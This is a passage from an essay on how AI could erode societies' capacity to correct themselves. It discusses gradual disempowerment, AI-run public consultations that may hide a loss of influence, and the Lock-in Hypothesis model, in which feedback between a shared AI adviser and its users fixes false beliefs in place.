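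*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) argues that scenarios like this one leave out how societies react. They include feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it, and they show people sliding towards disaster without serious opposition. In reality, people form movements, companies and governments clash, and trends can reverse. People also respond to what they expect, much as customers can ruin a sound bank by believing it will fail. The expectation of very powerful AI could therefore cause a major upheaval before the technology arrives.

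This is a good reason not to treat gradual disempowerment as inevitable, but Kulveit and colleagues consider why people might fail to stop it. Growing economic power can buy political influence, and AI-run security forces could make protest less effective. The disagreement is largely about whether people will react while they still have enough leverage. American polls showing support for slowing AI down suggest that people have begun to react, but this has not yet changed government policy.

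### Whether deliberation slows the drift or hides it

AI-mediated deliberation could be part of the reaction Jedlička expects. It could help millions of people notice a shared concern, agree on a demand and present it while governments still need their work and taxes. The remedies Kulveit and colleagues propose include faster, more representative democratic processes and AI delegates that argue for people's interests.

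They also warn that democratic procedures could survive while losing their effect. Politicians might rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is. An AI-run consultation would fit easily into such a system because it is cheap and, as the charity experiment showed, people can feel included without taking a more equal part. A government that no longer needed its citizens could hold more consultations than ever and ignore the results without consequences. Even a legal duty to respond would protect people only while they could stop the government from repealing it.

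The two possibilities would look different over several years. Researchers could record how many people take part and how satisfied they are, and separately how often the result makes officials change a published plan and give up money or power. If participation and satisfaction rise while such concessions become rarer, the consultations are hiding a loss of influence. It would also help to track the broader signs that Kulveit and colleagues suggest, such as the complexity of legislation and the share of policymaking done by AI.

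Giving the public more direct power might not solve the problem. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that a direct democracy would serve people better in the long run, because it would be more exposed to harmful changes in culture. If AI shapes what people believe, it will also partly shape the decisions of a government that follows public opinion closely.

### Settling on one view too early

A society can also lose its ability to correct mistakes without anybody taking power from it. Premature convergence happens when people settle on one shared view before the evidence justifies it, and then lose the means to revise it. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) shows how a shared AI adviser could cause this by learning from the same people it advises.

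In their model, one AI and N − 1 people estimate an unknown quantity. Each person keeps collecting imperfect evidence and tells the AI what they currently believe. The AI combines these beliefs and announces the result. Everyone then treats the announcement as independent evidence, although it partly consists of their own earlier opinions, so they count the same evidence twice. The AI learns from their increased confidence, and the process repeats.

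Let λ₁ be the weight that the AI gives each person's belief, and λ₂ the weight that each person gives the AI's. The group locks in a false belief if

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1.

Suppose 100 people consult the AI, each starting with one unit of confidence. The AI gives some weight to each person's opinion, and each person gives some weight to the AI's answer. If both weights are 0.05, each person gets back 100 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25 units after one round, and the repeated opinions fade over later rounds. If both weights are 0.2, each person gets back four units after one round and sixteen after two, although nobody has learned anything new. Old opinions then grow faster than new evidence arrives, so chance errors from the first few rounds determine what everyone ends up believing.

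With 100 people, weights only slightly above 0.1 are enough to lock in a false belief. A country of millions would not necessarily lock one in, because the weight given to each person probably falls as the group grows. The people in the model also never talk to each other, and the AI knows only what they tell it. Real AI systems learn from other things too, such as whether a computer program works, and real people sometimes check facts. Qiu and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how these forces balance against the feedback loop.

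They also ran a simulation in which 100 copies of a small language model played members of the public and another copy played a trusted authority that summarised their views. On one political topic, opinions started in two clusters and had almost merged after 200 rounds. This is weak evidence about people, because groups of language models tend to agree too readily.

Their data from real conversations with the models behind ChatGPT are more relevant. The variety of concepts in users' own messages fell after some new versions were released and stayed lower. However, variety increased over time in other cases, and a new version may attract different users or tasks. The data are consistent with the hypothesis but do not establish that a feedback loop caused the change.

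The danger is greater on questions of value, where no later event proves the majority wrong. Qiu and colleagues give the acceptance of slavery as an example of a harmful belief a society could converge on. A government could also entrench its values deliberately. Forethought points out that a regime could keep copying a loyal AI unchanged for as long as the regime lasted, whereas its human supporters can change their minds.

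If people converged on the same views too early, they would quarrel less and reach decisions faster, which would be easy to mistake for the success hoped for in the uplift essay. The essay says progress in collective reasoning has the advantage of reinforcing itself, but a shared error can also reinforce itself.

Developers could weaken the loop by asking some people for their views before they consult the AI, and by giving less weight to opinions that the AI has probably influenced. Communities could also keep using separate systems, an approach supported by the model by Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues. To check whether a society can still correct itself, researchers could show people strong new evidence against a widely shared belief and measure how much they change their minds. If regular users of a shared adviser change their minds much less than similar people who don't use it, the adviser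 may be making mistakes harder to correct.
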